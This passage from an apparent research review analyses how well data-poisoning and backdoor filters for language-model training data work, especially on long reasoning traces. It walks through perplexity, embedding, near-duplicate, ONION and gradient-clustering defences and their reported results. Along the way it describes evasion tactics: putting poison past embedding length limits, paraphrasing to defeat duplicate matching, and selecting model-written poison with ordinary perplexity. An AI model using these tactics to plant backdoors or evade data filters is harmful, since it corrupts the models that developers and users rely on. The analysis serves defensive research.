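A model computes one vector h_t for each token, and a filter needs one vector for the whole text. Mean pooling takes the average:

r(x) = (1/T) Σ h_t.

If m of the token vectors change by an average of δ, then r moves by (m/T)δ. Suppose the average change is 10 units long, and the means of chemistry and geometry traces lie 2 units apart. Changing 50 tokens moves r by 2.5 units in a 200-token text, which is more than the distance between the subjects, but by 0.1 units in a 5,000-token trace, a twentieth of that distance. The subjects stay 2 units apart at either length because nearly every part of a chemistry trace is about chemistry.

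Longer traces weaken spectral methods more, because variance depends on the square of the distance. If a trace is 25 times as long, the shift is 25 times smaller and the poison contributes 625 times less variance. The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires a shift of 24.5σ at a poison rate of 1%, where σ measures the spread of the pooled clean vectors. If the attacker changes 1% of the tokens in each poisoned trace, each changed token would have to move by about 2,450σ to produce that shift.

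This calculation may overstate the dilution. In a language model, each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so an insertion also changes the vectors that follow. m should count every vector that changes, which may be far more than 50, although the later changes are probably small.

*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) points out that two texts with different sets of token vectors can have almost the same mean, but finds that mean pooling still works well in modern text encoders. Both can be true because a vector can represent the overall meaning of a trace well even when one passage barely affects it.

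In real embedding models, differences of subject may shrink as texts get longer. Earlier researchers reported that the embeddings of longer texts vary less and are harder to tell apart. They called this length-induced collapse and attributed it to the attention mechanism. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) accepts that embeddings concentrate as texts grow, but argues that changes of meaning within a text predict the concentration better than length does. Texts that each cover many subjects have means near the middle of those subjects, and therefore near each other. If reasoning traces change subject in this way, the vectors of clean traces would lie closer together, and a filter would face less natural variation. The inserted passage would still be diluted, so it is unclear whether the filter would gain overall.

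Last-token pooling uses the vector at the final token, h_T, instead of an average, so it doesn't divide by T. Earlier tokens influence h_T through attention, which gives them weights that add up to 1. If an attention head weights all tokens equally, 50 inserted tokens out of 5,000 again get 1% of the weight. If the head gives each inserted token an attention score 5 points higher than the others, the exponential in the attention formula raises their share to 60%. So the effect of the insertion depends mainly on what the model has learned to attend to.

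A separate embedding model won't necessarily attend to the poison. The last token position is also unhelpful, because in clean-label poisoning the trace still reaches the correct answer. The model therefore predicts much the same thing at the end of a poisoned trace as at the end of a clean one.

Embedding models also limit the length of their input, commonly to 512 tokens in older models and 8,192 in many newer ones, and software often cuts off the rest without warning. For eight of the 11 teachers that Yang and colleagues used, the average trace was longer than 8,192 tokens. A 512-token limit covers about a tenth of a 5,000-token trace, and a 50-token passage inserted at a random position has a 9% chance of falling entirely within it. If it does, the passage makes up 10% of the pooled tokens instead of 1%. The limit therefore makes a few poisoned traces easier to detect, but it cuts off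 all or part of the passage in the others.

An attacker can hide the poison by placing it past the embedding model's length limit. In the concatenation attack of Chaudhari and colleagues, the added trace follows the original. If the original is longer than the limit, the clean and poisoned versions have exactly the same vector, so no score computed from it can separate them. The developer could split the trace into pieces, embed each one and average the results, but averaging would dilute the poison's signal again.

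### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicate detection treats a text as a set of shingles, which are runs of k consecutive tokens. A text of T tokens has T − k + 1 shingles if none of them repeats. The Jaccard similarity of two shingle sets A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

With k = 5, two traces that share only a 100-token passage have 96 shingles in common. If each trace is 150 tokens long, it has 146 shingles, so the two sets together contain 146 + 146 − 96 = 196 distinct shingles and the Jaccard similarity J is 96/196, or 0.49. If each trace is 5,000 tokens long, the two sets together contain 9,896 distinct shingles and J is about 0.01. Two clean traces from the same teacher might reach that value through stock phrases alone.

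The table repeats the calculations for other trace lengths. The first two columns of results assume 50 inserted tokens, each with 3 extra nats of loss, and the last column assumes a shared passage of 100 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Perplexity multiplied by | Share of the pooled vector | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.12 | 25% | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.16 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 1.03 | 1% | 0.01 |
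| 20,000 | 1.008 | 0.25% | 0.002 |

Comparing every pair of traces is impractical for large datasets, since 5.7 million traces form about 16 trillion pairs. MinHash estimates J from short summaries instead. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each shingle in the two sets combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts have the same minimum only if that shingle belongs to both. The probability of a match is therefore J. The program repeats this with, for example, 128 hash functions and uses the fraction of matches to estimate J. We would expect about 63 matches out of 128 for the 150-token traces. For the 5,000-token traces, we would expect 1.2, and there would be none 29% of the time.

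To avoid comparing every pair of summaries, programs usually divide each summary's 128 numbers into bands and compare two texts only if all the numbers in at least one band match. With 32 bands of four numbers, the probability of a comparison is 1 − (1 − J⁴)³², which is 85% for the short traces and about three in ten million for the long ones. If 250 poisoned traces of 5,000 tokens all contained the same 100-token passage, the expected number of comparisons among their 31,125 pairs would be less than 0.01.

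Exact-substring search avoids this dilution. It looks for any run of tokens above a minimum length, such as 50, that occurs in more than one place. The surrounding text doesn't affect the match, so the program finds a shared 100-token passage as reliably in a 5,000-token trace as in a 150-token one. Longer traces contain more harmless repetition, such as standard code or a quoted theorem, so the developer would have more matches to sort through.

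Paraphrasing harms both methods, and exact search fails first. If an attacker changes every tenth token of the passage, the longest shared run is nine tokens, so a search for runs of 50 finds nothing. Of the 96 shingles, 50 survive, which lowers the Jaccard similarity of the 150-token traces from 0.49 to 0.21. If the attacker changes every fifth token, no shingle survives and the similarity is zero at any trace length. Rewriting each passage with a language model, as in the merging version of the textbook attack, could easily change that many tokens.

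Length helps detection when the developer has an earlier copy of the dataset. If an attacker inserts 50 tokens into a 5,000-token trace and changes nothing else, the altered trace and the original have a Jaccard similarity of 0.99. Near-duplicate detection would match the two versions, and comparing them directly would then show the inserted text. But a developer who only removes duplicates might keep the poisoned copy and delete the clean one.

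### Gradients

A gradient says how training on a sample would change a model's weights. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each sample by the gradient of the output layer, the weight matrix W that turns the last hidden vector into a prediction for the next token. For a sample of T tokens it is

∇_W L = Σ (p_t − e_{y_t}) h_tᵀ,

where p_t is the vector of predicted probabilities at position t, e_{y_t} has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and h_t is the hidden vector. Each term is a matrix of rank one, meaning that it acts along a single direction. A sum of T such terms can have a rank of up to T, until it reaches the dimensions of the matrix itself.

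*GradSentry* measures how evenly the gradient spreads over its main directions. It computes the 16 largest singular values, divides each by their total to get proportions q₁ to q₁₆, and divides the entropy of these proportions, −Σ q_j log q_j, by log 16. The result is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of poison because, they argue, a poisoned sample teaches the ordinary task and the planted behaviour at once. Their tests used four question-answering datasets rather than long traces.

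The score could also rise with length alone. Suppose every token contributes equally and in its own direction. A three-token answer then scores log 3/log 16, or 0.40, and a 15-token answer scores 0.98. Any answer of 16 or more tokens scores 1, whether or not it is poisoned. The attacks in the *GradSentry* tests lengthened the answer by appending an advertisement for a web link, so length may explain part of the difference between clean and poisoned samples.

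Real gradients are less evenly spread than this. Hidden vectors tend to point in similar directions, and Zhao and colleagues found that the first 16 singular values captured nearly all of the gradient's energy in their data. This may not hold for a trace with thousands of tokens and several changes of approach. If the gradients of long clean traces spread over many directions, those traces could all score near the top of the scale, leaving little room for poisoned ones to score higher. A filter might then mostly rank traces by length or variety.

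Gradients have an advantage over pooled vectors because tokens the model predicts confidently contribute little to them. The length of p_t − e_{y_t} is at most 0.014 when the model gave the correct token a probability of 99%, and at least 0.95 when it gave it 5%. One surprising token can therefore weigh as much as 67 predictable ones if their hidden vectors are equally long, so a surprising insertion is diluted less than its share of the tokens suggests. But clean traces also contain many surprising tokens.

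Length and surprise seem hard to separate in measurements by Yang and colleagues. They computed the size of each trace's gradient under Qwen-2.5-7B, normalised for length. The average was 74 to 84 for the three teachers with the shortest traces and 33 to 46 for the other eight. But those three also had the highest loss per token, which could explain the difference by itself.

### Poison that length does not dilute

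The dilution in these examples comes from keeping m fixed while T grows. When the poison runs through the whole trace, m grows with T. This is plausible when the attacker controls the teacher, as in the attack by Draganov and colleagues. Suppose every token of such a trace scores 0.05 nats higher than it would in a clean one. The average then rises by 0.05 nats at any length, while its random variation shrinks as the trace gets longer. With the earlier standard deviation of 2 nats per token, the shift is 0.35 standard deviations of the average at 200 tokens and 1.8 at 5,000, so longer traces would be easier to catch. Differences between clean traces would still limit the gain, and a teacher's poisoned text may not score any higher than its clean text.

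The concatenation attack also avoids dilution, since it adds a whole second trace that could be as long as the first. But a reasoning model wrote the added text in the same style as the rest, so δ may be close to zero apart from the bridging phrase, and perplexity may barely change. Scoring the trace in segments helps when the shift mδ/T is small because m/T is small, but not when it is small because δ is.

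When many samples share a signature, a filter can also avoid dilution by counting that signature across the dataset. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each response by its word counts, with more weight on words that few responses contain (TF-IDF). Poisoned responses with the same malicious sentence then form a tight cluster, while clean ones are scattered.

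The simplest version of the weighting gives a word that occurs in n of N traces a weight of ln(N/n). If a fictional book title appears in ten of 1,000 traces, its weight is 4.6, compared with 0.105 for a word that appears in 900. One mention of the title counts as much as about 44 mentions of the common word. But a legitimate chemical term that occurs in only ten traces gets the same weight as the title, so rarity alone does not identify the poison.

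The weighting also does not entirely remove dilution. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that a short malicious output makes little statistical difference in a long text, and in an earlier step they split each response into sentences to compare it with a trusted model's output. They discarded samples above a length of 500, so their experiments do not test whether one shared sentence is enough to cluster traces with thousands of tokens of other text.

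## Experiments on short text: perplexity filters

Perplexity filters should work best on short text, where a few odd words raise the perplexity of the whole sample more. The tests from before 2025 are dated, since they used small classifiers or early instruction-tuned models, often with samples no longer than a sentence. They are still informative because the researchers knew which samples were poisoned and could count how many a filter caught.

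### Ranking film reviews with GPT-2

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, poisoned the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They wanted a classifier to treat any mention of "James Bond: No Time to Die" as praise. To make the poisoned sentences, an algorithm started with sentences that mentioned the film and used gradients to choose replacement words until none of the title remained, leaving fragments such as "j flows brilliantly". With 50 of these sentences in the training set, the classifier labeled 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive.

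A perplexity filter missed most of the poisoned sentences in an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, although the sentences were in broken English, which should be easy for such a filter to find. They ranked 6,970 training sentences, 50 of them poisoned, by perplexity under GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. On average over three trigger phrases, the 622 highest-ranked sentences, about 9% of the data, contained 18 of the poisoned ones and missed the other 32. That is a TPR of 36% at an FPR of 8.7%, four times better than chance. The filter missed so many because many genuine reviews also had high perplexity, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites", which is good English but hard to predict.

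Distance in representation space worked better. Wallace and colleagues ranked training sentences by their distance from the nearest misclassified test sentence that contained the trigger phrase, starting with the closest. They found 42 of the 50 poisoned sentences, but only after inspecting 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data. The developer must also already know the trigger phrase, so the method can help clean up after an attack but can't filter out unknown poison.

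Perplexity filtering did no better in a later test on the same dataset. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that a developer ranking samples by GPT-2 perplexity would have to inspect about 20,000 to find 80% of the poison. For a trigger defined by a text pattern, the number might be 35,000 to 40,000. The full dataset, which includes sentence fragments, has 67,439 entries. If the study used all of them, 20,000 is about 30% of the data and 40,000 is about 59%.

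### Loss under a model trained on the poison

A developer can also score each sample by the loss of a model that has trained on the suspect data. Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) with the 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions. They trained it on about 500 samples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity tasks, with 100 poisoned samples among them. Each poisoned sample was a negative text that mentioned James Bond and carried a positive label.

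After two epochs, the researchers computed the loss on every sample and deleted those with the highest loss. Deleting 6.3% of the training set removed half of the poisoned samples, along with roughly five clean samples for each poisoned one. They then retrained on the rest. The new model misclassified 35.2% of negative James Bond texts as positive, compared with 92.8% without a defence, and its validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

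This is a much better trade-off than Wallace and colleagues got with GPT-2, and the wrong labels probably explain most of the difference. Any model that has begun to learn the task assigns a low probability to a positive label on a hostile review. Clean-label poisoning of a reasoning trace creates no such mismatch between text and label.

The result also depends heavily on when the developer computes the loss:

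| Training before scoring | Data deleted to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| 6 epochs | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model assigns low probability to all the samples. After six epochs it has learned the poisoned samples too, and the filter does slightly worse than deleting samples at random. Wan and colleagues could work out when to apply the filter because they knew which samples were poisoned, but a developer facing a real attack would not know this.

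Stopping training early may be simpler than filtering and retraining, and it gives a similar trade-off with less computation. After only two epochs, with nothing deleted, the attack worked on 21.4% of the texts and accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs.

### ONION: deleting one word at a time

A whole-sentence score mixes the trigger with everything else in the sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed testing each word separately:

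1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the full sentence with GPT-2.
2. Delete the i-th word and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what remains.
3. Give the word a suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, the fall in perplexity that its deletion causes.
4. Remove every word whose score exceeds a threshold t.

In "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" makes the sentence much more predictable, so "cf" gets a high score. Deleting "love" makes the sentence less predictable, so "love" should get a low or negative score.

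Qi and colleagues designed ONION mainly to clean the inputs of a model already in use, and it removes words instead of whole samples. On film reviews with rare words as triggers, it found 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were triggers. It also removed at least one word, usually a rare one, from 29% of clean reviews. This hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, but a developer who used the same threshold to delete whole training samples would lose all of those clean reviews. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) adapts ONION to detect whole poisoned samples by treating a large change in perplexity after a word is deleted as a sign of poisoning.

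Qi and colleagues tested the word-removing version of ONION on training data. They stripped the flagged words from poisoned reviews and then trained BERT, a small text model, on the cleaned reviews. For rare-word triggers, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 13%. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, it fell only to 97%. They explain that ONION rarely removes every word of such a sentence and that the leftover words still act as the trigger. The sentence is also fluent, so deleting one of its words may well raise the perplexity.

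ONION requires a lot of computation on long traces. A 20-word sentence takes 21 model calls, one for the full text and one for each deletion, and the model processes 400 words in all. If we count each token as a word, a 5,000-token trace takes 5,001 calls, and the model processes 25 million tokens. The trace is 250 times as long as the sentence but requires 62,500 times as much processing. For 114,000 traces of that length, about the size of OpenThoughts, the total is 2.9 trillion tokens. A program could roughly halve this by reusing its computation for the text before each deletion. GPT-2 can't process a 5,000-token trace directly because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

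Longer text also dilutes a trigger word's effect on perplexity. A word that raises the perplexity of a 20-word sentence by 65% raises that of a 5,000-token trace by only 0.2%.

### Re-tests of ONION on newer data

In 2025, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used ONION as a baseline for their own method, which clusters responses by word count. They inserted "QC", "Qt" or "GF" into the source sentences of two Chinese–English translation datasets. ONION caught every poisoned sample in both, but also flagged 76.5% of the clean samples in the first dataset and 85.4% in the second. Llama-2-7B models trained on the remaining samples no longer showed the planted behaviour, but their translations got worse. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, fell from 52.4 to 47.3 on the first dataset and from 48.8 to 46.3 on the second.

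The threshold accounts for much of this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues set it to zero, reasoning that a developer with an unknown dataset has nothing to tune it on. A clean sentence then passes only if no single deletion lowers its perplexity. A 5,000-token trace has 5,000 chances to fail, so ONION would presumably flag almost every trace at that threshold.

In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead calibrated the threshold on clean data, so that ONION flagged about 5% of clean samples. They tested four kinds of trigger on news items, short questions and Alpaca (general instructions). In one attack, the trigger is tone. A language model rewrites ordinary requests to sound, for example, hostile or humble, so no particular word has to recur. The table gives the share of samples that ONION flagged, with a dash where they reported no result.

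| Samples | News items | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.3% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Poisoned: two inserted words, "instantly" and "frankly" | 50.5% | 52.4% | 9.7% |
| Poisoned: "Current year: 2024" at the start | 5.3% | 5.8% | – |
| Poisoned: a fixed sentence structure | – | 2.4% | – |
| Poisoned: emotional tone | 5.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% |

With a sensible threshold, ONION still caught half of the samples with inserted words in the news items and questions. In the news items, a random sample with inserted words scored higher than a random clean one 94% of the time. In Alpaca, this happened only 56% of the time, perhaps because open-ended instructions vary more in their wording.

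Against the other triggers, ONION did no better than chance. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) had similarly found that, for models that generate text, ONION missed many more poisoned sentences than it caught when the trigger fit the sentence's grammar. The emotional attack still worked when Liu and colleagues used ONION as designed, to strip suspicious words from the inputs of six poisoned models. Its success rate on Alpaca stayed above 97%.

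### When a language model writes the poison

Attackers no longer need to insert odd words by hand. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) compares hand-made and model-written poison for the same two goals. In one attack, the trained model should mention McDonald's in its replies. In the other, it should refuse harmless requests. The hand-made versions inserted "at McDonald's" at a random point in a reply or replaced the whole reply with a stock refusal. For the other versions, GPT-3.5-turbo received an instruction to mention the brand or to explain why it could not answer, and wrote the replies itself. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, computed the perplexity of 5,200 samples of each type:

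| Replies | Brand mention | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Hand-made poison | 7.38 | 8.32 |
| Model-written poison | 4.86 | 3.68 |

The attacker's aim is the same in both poisoned rows, yet the average perplexity of a brand mention drops from 7.38 to 4.86 when a model writes it. Model-written refusals are slightly more predictable than clean replies. Perplexity rises with broken or out-of-place language, so the attacker's intent affects it only if the attacker writes clumsily.

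Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, found a larger gap in the wrong direction. Their poisoned replies did ordinary tasks, such as summarising a product review, but included an advertisement for a fictional company called Gibble. Gemma2-27B wrote the replies and revised them repeatedly, while a second model rated each draft for bias. With 25 of these replies among 10,000 training samples, the teacher model advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries, and a student trained on the teacher's output did so in 76.9%.

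The poisoned replies had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign ones. A filter that deletes the samples with the highest perplexity would therefore remove mostly benign replies and slightly increase the poisoned share of the data.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues reported only the averages and did not test a threshold, but a rough calculation shows what different cuts might do. It assumes that the logarithm of perplexity follows a normal distribution in both the clean and the poisoned samples, centred on the published averages, with an invented standard deviation of 0.5. Each cut in the table deletes 10% of the clean samples, and the two-sided cut takes 5% from each end.

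| Poison | High cut removes | Low cut removes | Two-sided cut removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibble advertisements | 0.7% | 46% | 32% |
| McDonald's, hand-made | 50% | 0.5% | 36% |
| McDonald's, model-written | 20% | 4% | 13% |
| Refusals, model-written | 8% | 12% | 10% |

With the Gibble advertisements, the high cut would delete about 1,000 clean samples and probably none of the 25 poisoned ones. The low cut would catch 11 or 12 of the poisoned samples, and the two-sided cut about eight. A two-sided cut therefore helps when the developer can't tell whether the poisoned samples have unusually high or low perplexity, but it misses two-thirds of the advertisements. It doesn't help against the model-written refusals, because their average perplexity is too close to that of clean text. If the poisoned replies vary less than the clean ones, which is plausible when one model writes them all to the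 same recipe, a two-sided cut would catch even fewer of them.

Even the advantage against the Gibble advertisements may come more from who wrote the text than from the advertising. The benign replies came from a collection of older language datasets, which probably include many answers written by people, while a language model wrote all the poison. In a distillation dataset, a model also writes the clean text. The McDonald's experiment is the closer parallel because its clean replies came from GPT-4, and the gap there was small. An attacker can also measure perplexity and keep only the drafts that score near the middle.

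### The choice of scoring model

All the ONION experiments described so far, and the two rankings of film reviews, used GPT-2 as the scoring model. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, so it can assign high perplexity to specialised text that isn't poisoned. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) therefore ran ONION with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on source code.

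These studies used different data, attacks and scoring models, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the scoring model. Only Wan and colleagues changed the scoring model while keeping the poison fixed. They used the same model at three stages of training, and the amount of data they had to delete still varied more than eightfold.

The Gibble result also depends on which model scores the text. Gemma2-27B both generated the poisoned replies and scored them, and a model tends to assign low perplexity to its own output. A different scorer might have shown a smaller gap, or no gap, between poisoned and benign replies.

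A developer filtering reasoning traces faces the same difficulty. Scoring with the teacher model would keep the perplexity of ordinary formulas and code low. But if the attacker used that teacher to write the planted passages, those passages would have low perplexity too. An unrelated model might assign higher perplexity to them, but also to much of the clean mathematics around them.

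## Experiments on short text: clustering hidden states, gradients and responses

A perplexity filter scores each sample by how well a language model predicts it. Other filters compare samples with one another or measure how each one would change a model's weights. Several groups have built such filters for language-model training data since 2022 and tested them mostly on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and mostly with answers a few words long.

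### CUBE and its false positives

CUBE, which Cui and colleagues published in 2022, looks for unusual hidden states. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, describe how it works on a model that generates text:

1. Train the target model on the suspect data for one epoch.
2. Record the model's last hidden state for each sample.
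3. Compress these vectors to fewer dimensions and group them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for regions where points lie close together and leaves isolated points ungrouped.
4. Delete the samples that the clustering marks as outliers.
5. Train the model again on the rest.

Activation clustering always splits the samples with each label into two clusters. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, and the developer can run it on a whole dataset without labels.

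Zhao and colleagues compared CUBE with two later filters, GraCeFul and their own GradSentry, on four question-answering datasets. They poisoned a tenth of the samples in each. Four kinds of trigger gave 16 tests. They report recall and F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the fraction of deleted samples that really are poisoned). A developer would also want the FPR, which follows from these scores. With TP poisoned samples caught, FN missed and FP clean samples deleted by mistake,

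F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If the filter catches all P poisoned samples, then TP = P and FN = 0, so

FP = 2P(1 − F1) / F1.

WebQA has 3,401 training samples, of which 340 were poisoned. When the trigger was a set of odd words, GradSentry caught all 340 with an F1 of 71.5%, which means it also deleted about 271 of the 3,061 clean samples, an FPR of 8.9%. With the other three triggers, the FPR was between 8.0% and 9.6%.

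The table gives the TPR and the derived FPR for the odd-word trigger on all four datasets.

| Dataset | CUBE: TPR, FPR | GraCeFul: TPR, FPR | GradSentry: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100%, 20% | 88.5%, 0% | 100%, 8.9% |
| FreebaseQA | 100%, 34% | 100%, 0% | 100%, under 0.1% |
| CoQA | 100%, 44% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.1% |
| NQ | 100%, 9% | 99.4%, 0% | 100%, 0.6% |

CUBE caught at least 98% of the poisoned samples in all 16 tests, but it also deleted 9% to 48% of the clean ones. Wu and colleagues ran it on WebQA with Vicuna-7B, and their scores imply that it deleted 69% to 82% of the clean samples.

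These deletions made the trained models less accurate. Wu and colleagues measured 47.2% accuracy without a filter and 38.1% after CUBE, using Llama-2-7B and the odd-word trigger on WebQA. Filtering was also slow, because CUBE has to train the model before clustering. On CoQA it took 114 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for an ordinary training run.

The false positives probably come from natural groups in the clean data. When Wu and colleagues plotted the hidden states for FreebaseQA, the clean samples formed clusters some distance apart. A filter that treats distance from the main group as a sign of poison will also delete the smaller clean groups. These datasets contain only short factual questions, and a collection of reasoning traces that mixes mathematics, programming and medicine would presumably split into more groups.

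### GraCeFul and the gradients of single samples

Wu and colleagues wanted a filter that would separate the two kinds of sample more cleanly and would not need a training run first. GraCeFul uses gradients from the original model:

1. Compute the gradient matrix of the output layer for each sample on its own.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves running from slow to fast.
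3. Keep the slowest eighth in each direction, which is 1/64 of the numbers.
4. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
5. Divide the samples into two clusters by the angle between their vectors.
6. Delete the smaller cluster.

Earlier work that analysed learning by frequency found that models learn a planted behaviour faster than an ordinary task, which is the reason for using the cosine transform. But that finding is only loosely linked to this transform. The rows of the matrix follow the order of the vocabulary and the columns follow the order of the hidden units, and both orders are largely arbitrary. Renumbering the hidden units would change which parts of the gradient count as slow waves without changing what the model does. The transform may work mainly by compressing the gradient.

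Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger, again with a 10% poisoning rate. On FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA, GraCeFul caught between 98.4% and 100% of the poisoned samples and deleted almost no clean ones. On WebQA it caught only 87% to 89%, which left about 40 poisoned samples in the training set, yet the attack success rate after training was 0%. Accuracy on WebQA was 45.7%, close to the 47.2% without a filter.

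The last step assumes that the dataset contains poisoned samples and that they are the minority. When Zhao and colleagues gave GraCeFul clean datasets, it still made two clusters and deleted the smaller one, which contained 48% of WebQA, 22% of CoQA, 8% of NQ and 4% of FreebaseQA. If more than half of the samples are poisoned, the same step deletes the clean ones.

Memory is another limit. For Llama-2-7B, the compressed gradient in step 3 still has about two million numbers. At four bytes each, 5,000 samples need roughly 41 gigabytes, and 114,000 traces would need over 900.

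### RFTC and the retest of GraCeFul

Chen, Zhang and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 and looked only at the words of the responses. Their filter, RFTC, has two stages. The first picks out suspicious samples and the second clusters them:

1. Have a small reference model answer each prompt.
2. Split the sample's own response into sentences, and find what share of the two-word sequences in each sentence also occur in the reference answer.
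3. Mark the sample as suspicious if the share is below 10% for any sentence.
4. Represent each suspicious response by its TF-IDF word counts.
5. Group these with k-means, choosing up to ten clusters by how much each additional cluster reduces the spread.
6. Treat the most scattered cluster as clean and delete all the others.

The last step works only if the poisoned responses share some text. In these experiments each one contained a stock sentence, such as "Get out of my way!" at the end of a translation.

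On two Chinese–English translation datasets, RFTC caught 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of 0.0%. Neither stage did as well alone. The first stage flagged 11% to 15% of the clean samples, and the second deleted 23% to 44% of them when run on 10,000 translations with 1% poison.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran GraCeFul on their data, and it did much worse than in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Its TPR on translation ranged from 34% to 100%. They attribute this to its assumption of a single trigger and its sensitivity to noise. The results fit the first explanation well if we sort them by the number of malicious sentences in the poison:

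| Trigger | Malicious sentences | TPR, IWSLT2017 translation | TPR, WMT18 translation | TPR, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 3 | 49.3% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Pairs of interjections | 3 | 34.0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Sentence structure | 1 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 100% |

With one malicious sentence, GraCeFul caught nearly all the poisoned samples, as Wu and colleagues had found. With three, it sometimes caught only about a third or two-thirds of them. Three different sentences probably produce three groups of gradients, and GraCeFul makes only two clusters, so it can put one or two of those groups in with the clean samples. Wu and colleagues used the same malicious sentence in all their attacks, so their tests could not reveal this problem.

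RFTC may have a milder version of the same problem. In the test with inserted words at 1% poison, it caught only 65.4% of the poisoned samples, again close to two-thirds. It allows more than two clusters, but if one malicious group ends up in the scattered cluster, the filter keeps the whole group.

GraCeFul deleted 17% to 21% of the clean samples in CoQA, even in the test with only one malicious sentence, so the number of sentences does not explain the false positives. Wu and colleagues found almost no false positives on the same dataset. Part of the reason may be that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used poison rates of 1% to 5% in their main experiments, which left less poison to form a cluster. They also describe computing the gradient on the combined prompt and response. In the version of CoQA that Wu and colleagues used, prompts average 467 tokens and answers average five. If Chen, Zhang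 and colleagues included the prompt in the loss and Wu and colleagues included only the answer, the malicious sentence would have influenced the gradient much less in the first study. Wu and colleagues do not say which they used.

Removing most of the poisoned samples may not stop an attack. On WMT18 with inserted words, GraCeFul caught 83.8% of the poison, but the attack still worked on 61.6% of the test prompts, down from 85.3%. Judging from the published scores, roughly 90 poisoned samples remained. On WebQA, about 40 remained and the attack failed. These two cases do not establish a threshold, because the attacks and tasks were different, but they are consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned samples to work.

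RFTC would be hard to apply to reasoning traces, mainly because of its first stage. Two models can solve the same problem with traces that share very few phrases, whereas two good translations of a sentence share many. Taking the minimum over sentences makes this worse, because a single sentence below the threshold is enough to flag a trace. If each sentence in a clean trace has only a 1% chance of falling below the threshold, a trace of 300 sentences has a 95% chance of containing at least one that does, so the filter would mark almost every trace as suspicious. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging a response against a reference is difficult when the task has no fixed answer.

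RFTC also removes samples from unpoisoned datasets, because it deletes every cluster but one. It removed 4.7% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.4% of CoQA.

### GradSentry and the spread of each gradient

GradSentry, from May 2026, drops the clustering and scores each sample separately:

1. Compute the gradient of the output layer for one sample, again using the original model.
2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and of the columns.
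3. Score how evenly the 16 largest singular values of this smaller matrix are spread, from 0 to 1 (the spectral entropy).
4. After scoring all the samples, draw a smooth curve of how many have each score, and set the threshold at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If there aren't two clear peaks, use 0.7.
5. Delete the samples above the threshold.

A sample's score does not depend on the other samples, which only affect the threshold, so the filter does not rely on poison being rare or forming one group. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per short sample, and the program keeps only one number for each, so memory is not a problem.

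Zhao and colleagues report that GradSentry had 100% recall in all 16 tests and that the attack success rate after training was always 0%. Nearly all the false positives were in WebQA. On clean data, GradSentry kept over 99% of the samples in the other three datasets but deleted 10.6% of WebQA, close to the 8% to 10% it deleted when poison was present.

GradSentry caught every poisoned sample at every poison rate tested, from 1% to 90%. At rates above 50%, its F1 averaged 98.8%, while the scores of CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less. F1 is misleading at these rates because high scores are easy to get. Deleting the entire dataset gives an F1 of 67% when half of it is poisoned and 95% when 90% is. Scores of 50% or less still show that clustering failed badly.

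Low poison rates are more relevant to public datasets, and GradSentry's F1 averaged 82.4% at rates of 5% and below. Even if the filter works equally well at every rate, F1 falls as poisoned samples get rarer, because the number of clean samples the filter deletes stays about the same. At a poison rate of 1%, WebQA would contain 34 poisoned samples and 3,367 clean ones. With an FPR of 9%, the filter would delete about 300 clean samples to remove those 34, and F1 would be about 18%.

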